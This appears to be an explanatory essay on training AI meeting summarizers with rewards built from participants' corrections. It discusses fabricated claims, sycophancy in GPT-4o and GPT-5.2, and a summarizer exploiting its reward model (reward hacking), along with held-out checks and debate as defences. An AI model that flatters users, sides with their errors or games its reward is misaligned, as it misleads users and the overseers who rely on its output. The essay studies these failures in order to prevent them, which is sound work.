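$$\frac{1}{|z|}\log\frac{q(z \mid h)}{q(z)}$$

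Here $|z|$ is the length of the notes. An invented claim is no more probable with the conversation than without it, so it either leaves the reward unchanged or lowers it. The share of fabricated or distorted claims fell from 11.0% with instructions alone to 4.3% with the full reward, and the number of supported claims more than doubled. Without the second part of the reward, the share was 6.5%.

A model rewarded only for the accuracy of its final notes scored 8.79 out of 10 on that measure, close to the full system's 9.00. Yet a chatbot that relied on this model's notes did worse on user satisfaction than a chatbot with no notes. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to errors and omissions in the model's earlier notes, which led the chatbot to false assumptions. The users were simulated and GPT-4.1 judged their satisfaction, so real users might have reacted differently.

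Training with automatic rewards can therefore remove many unsupported claims without participants' help, so it makes sense to save their time for errors that a transcript can't reveal, such as a misheard word or a wrong guess about what someone meant.

### Flattery and vagueness

A model rewarded for approval learns to write whatever people approve of. Ben may prefer "Ben rightly pointed out that signs were out" to "Ben said signs were out". Both report his claim correctly, but the first also implies that he was right. If each participant received a separate summary, a reward model that predicts individual preferences could help produce four flattering versions of the same meeting. Giving everyone the same text prevents that, because Chloe would object to "rightly". But it also encourages vagueness, since "Colleagues discussed the signs" is unlikely to offend anyone.

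In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively agreeable. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

Later models can still be sycophantic, meaning they agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a model a question on the same subject. GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one on 5.7% of moral questions when it could read the whole earlier conversation. The rate was 41.2% when it instead received short notes from Mem0, a commercial memory program. On scientific and medical questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

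The notes tended to keep what the user believed and leave out the assistant's corrections. If users admitted their mistake during the conversation, the effect on moral questions mostly disappeared. Bensal and colleagues didn't train any model on approval, so their results don't show that approval causes sycophancy. But a summary that keeps "Signs were out" and drops Chloe's denial is much like those notes. An assistant that relied on it at the next meeting might side with Ben, and if Ben gave its minutes a high rating, a developer who trained on that rating would be rewarding the mistake.

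### Training on corrections

A developer can avoid much of this by collecting corrections to individual claims instead of overall approval. When Chloe replaces "Ben said" with "Chloe said", the original and corrected texts have the same length and tone. A reward model trained on that pair has to learn from the name rather than from brevity or compliments.

Software-generated pairs need more care. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. In each of their pairs, one answer was more accurate than the other. Accurate answers tend to be shorter, and the model might have learned just to write less, so the researchers used only pairs in which the answers' lengths differed by at most about 10%. Participants' corrections could train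 a summarizer in the same way.

Corrections also show where the error is. Roit and colleagues gave each summary a single reward, so the words that caused a low score had to be inferred during training. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead focuses training on the passages that a model has invented.

People can make false corrections. Bakker and colleagues asked participants to rate every statement twice, and left those who answered inconsistently out of the reward model's training data. This removes careless raters, but a person who lies consistently will pass. If Ben changes "Ben said signs were out" to "Signs were clearly visible" in every version he sees, his answers will look reliable.

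The developer should therefore check corrections about who said what against the recording, and accept corrections about meaning only from the speaker. Ben's new sentence is about the warehouse floor, so it shouldn't enter the training data unless outside evidence supports it. This checking takes time, but one missed false correction could teach the model to repeat the error in other people's summaries.

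### Recordings that the model never trains on

Even honest corrections produce an imperfect reward model, and a summarizer trained against it for long enough is likely to exploit its mistakes. To detect this, the developer can set aside perhaps 200 recorded meetings from organizations that don't appear in the training data. People list who said what in each recording, and these lists are used only for testing. If predicted approval keeps rising while the share of correctly credited claims falls, the developer should stop training and return to an earlier version. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a similar rule to protect their model's general abilities, and stopped training if its score on any test of those abilities fell by more than 10%.

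The final evaluation has to use a different check from the one that rewarded the model during training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a fast version of a claim checker during training and the original version for the final evaluation. This was sensible, but both versions extract and check claims in much the same way, so they may miss the same errors. People who listen to the recording provide a slower but more independent check.

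A second model can also make the judge harder to fool. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model solves a mathematics problem and another criticizes the solution. An LLM judge reads the exchange and votes eight times on whether the solution is right. If six votes favour the first model, its reward is 0.75. The researchers report that debate reduced reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing the task well) compared with a judge that sees only the solution. A critic of the warehouse minutes could point out that Ben never mentions Monday. But a critic that reads the same transcript as the summarizer can't discover that the software misheard Chloe, so the developer still needs the recordings.

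### Getting ratings from every side

A reward model learns most from the people who respond. If managers return their forms and injured employees don't, it may learn to favour minutes written the way managers like. The developer can record who was asked and who answered, and remind the people who didn't. A reward model that takes each person's words as input can also predict a score for someone who never replied, so the developer could still require an acceptable score for every party. The predictions will be least reliable for people who differ most from those who answered, and these may include the people summaries are most likely to leave out.

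The ratings are affordable. Bakker and colleagues paid participants an average of £15 an hour, and the whole study cost about £46,000. At that rate, paying four people to spend ten minutes each checking a meeting's minutes would cost £10, or £50,000 for 5,000 meetings. Checking the corrections against recordings would add to the cost, but the total would still be small compared with what large AI companies spend on training.

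Privacy is a harder problem. Bakker and colleagues could avoid collecting identifying information because their participants were strangers discussing public policy, but corrections to accident minutes show who was hurt and who blames whom. Deleting the names would keep the model from learning who said what. Replacing each name with a consistent pseudonym would preserve that information, but coworkers could still recognize the accident. Consent is also doubtful if the request comes from a participant's employer or from an office about to decide their asylum claim.

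A developer could instead pay volunteers to hold recorded meetings and correct the summaries afterwards. Everyone could consent in advance, every side would take part, and the recording would show who said what. The volunteers could also act out an accident on camera. But nobody's compensation claim would depend on the summary, so the reward model would learn little about how people correct summaries when they have a reason to lie.
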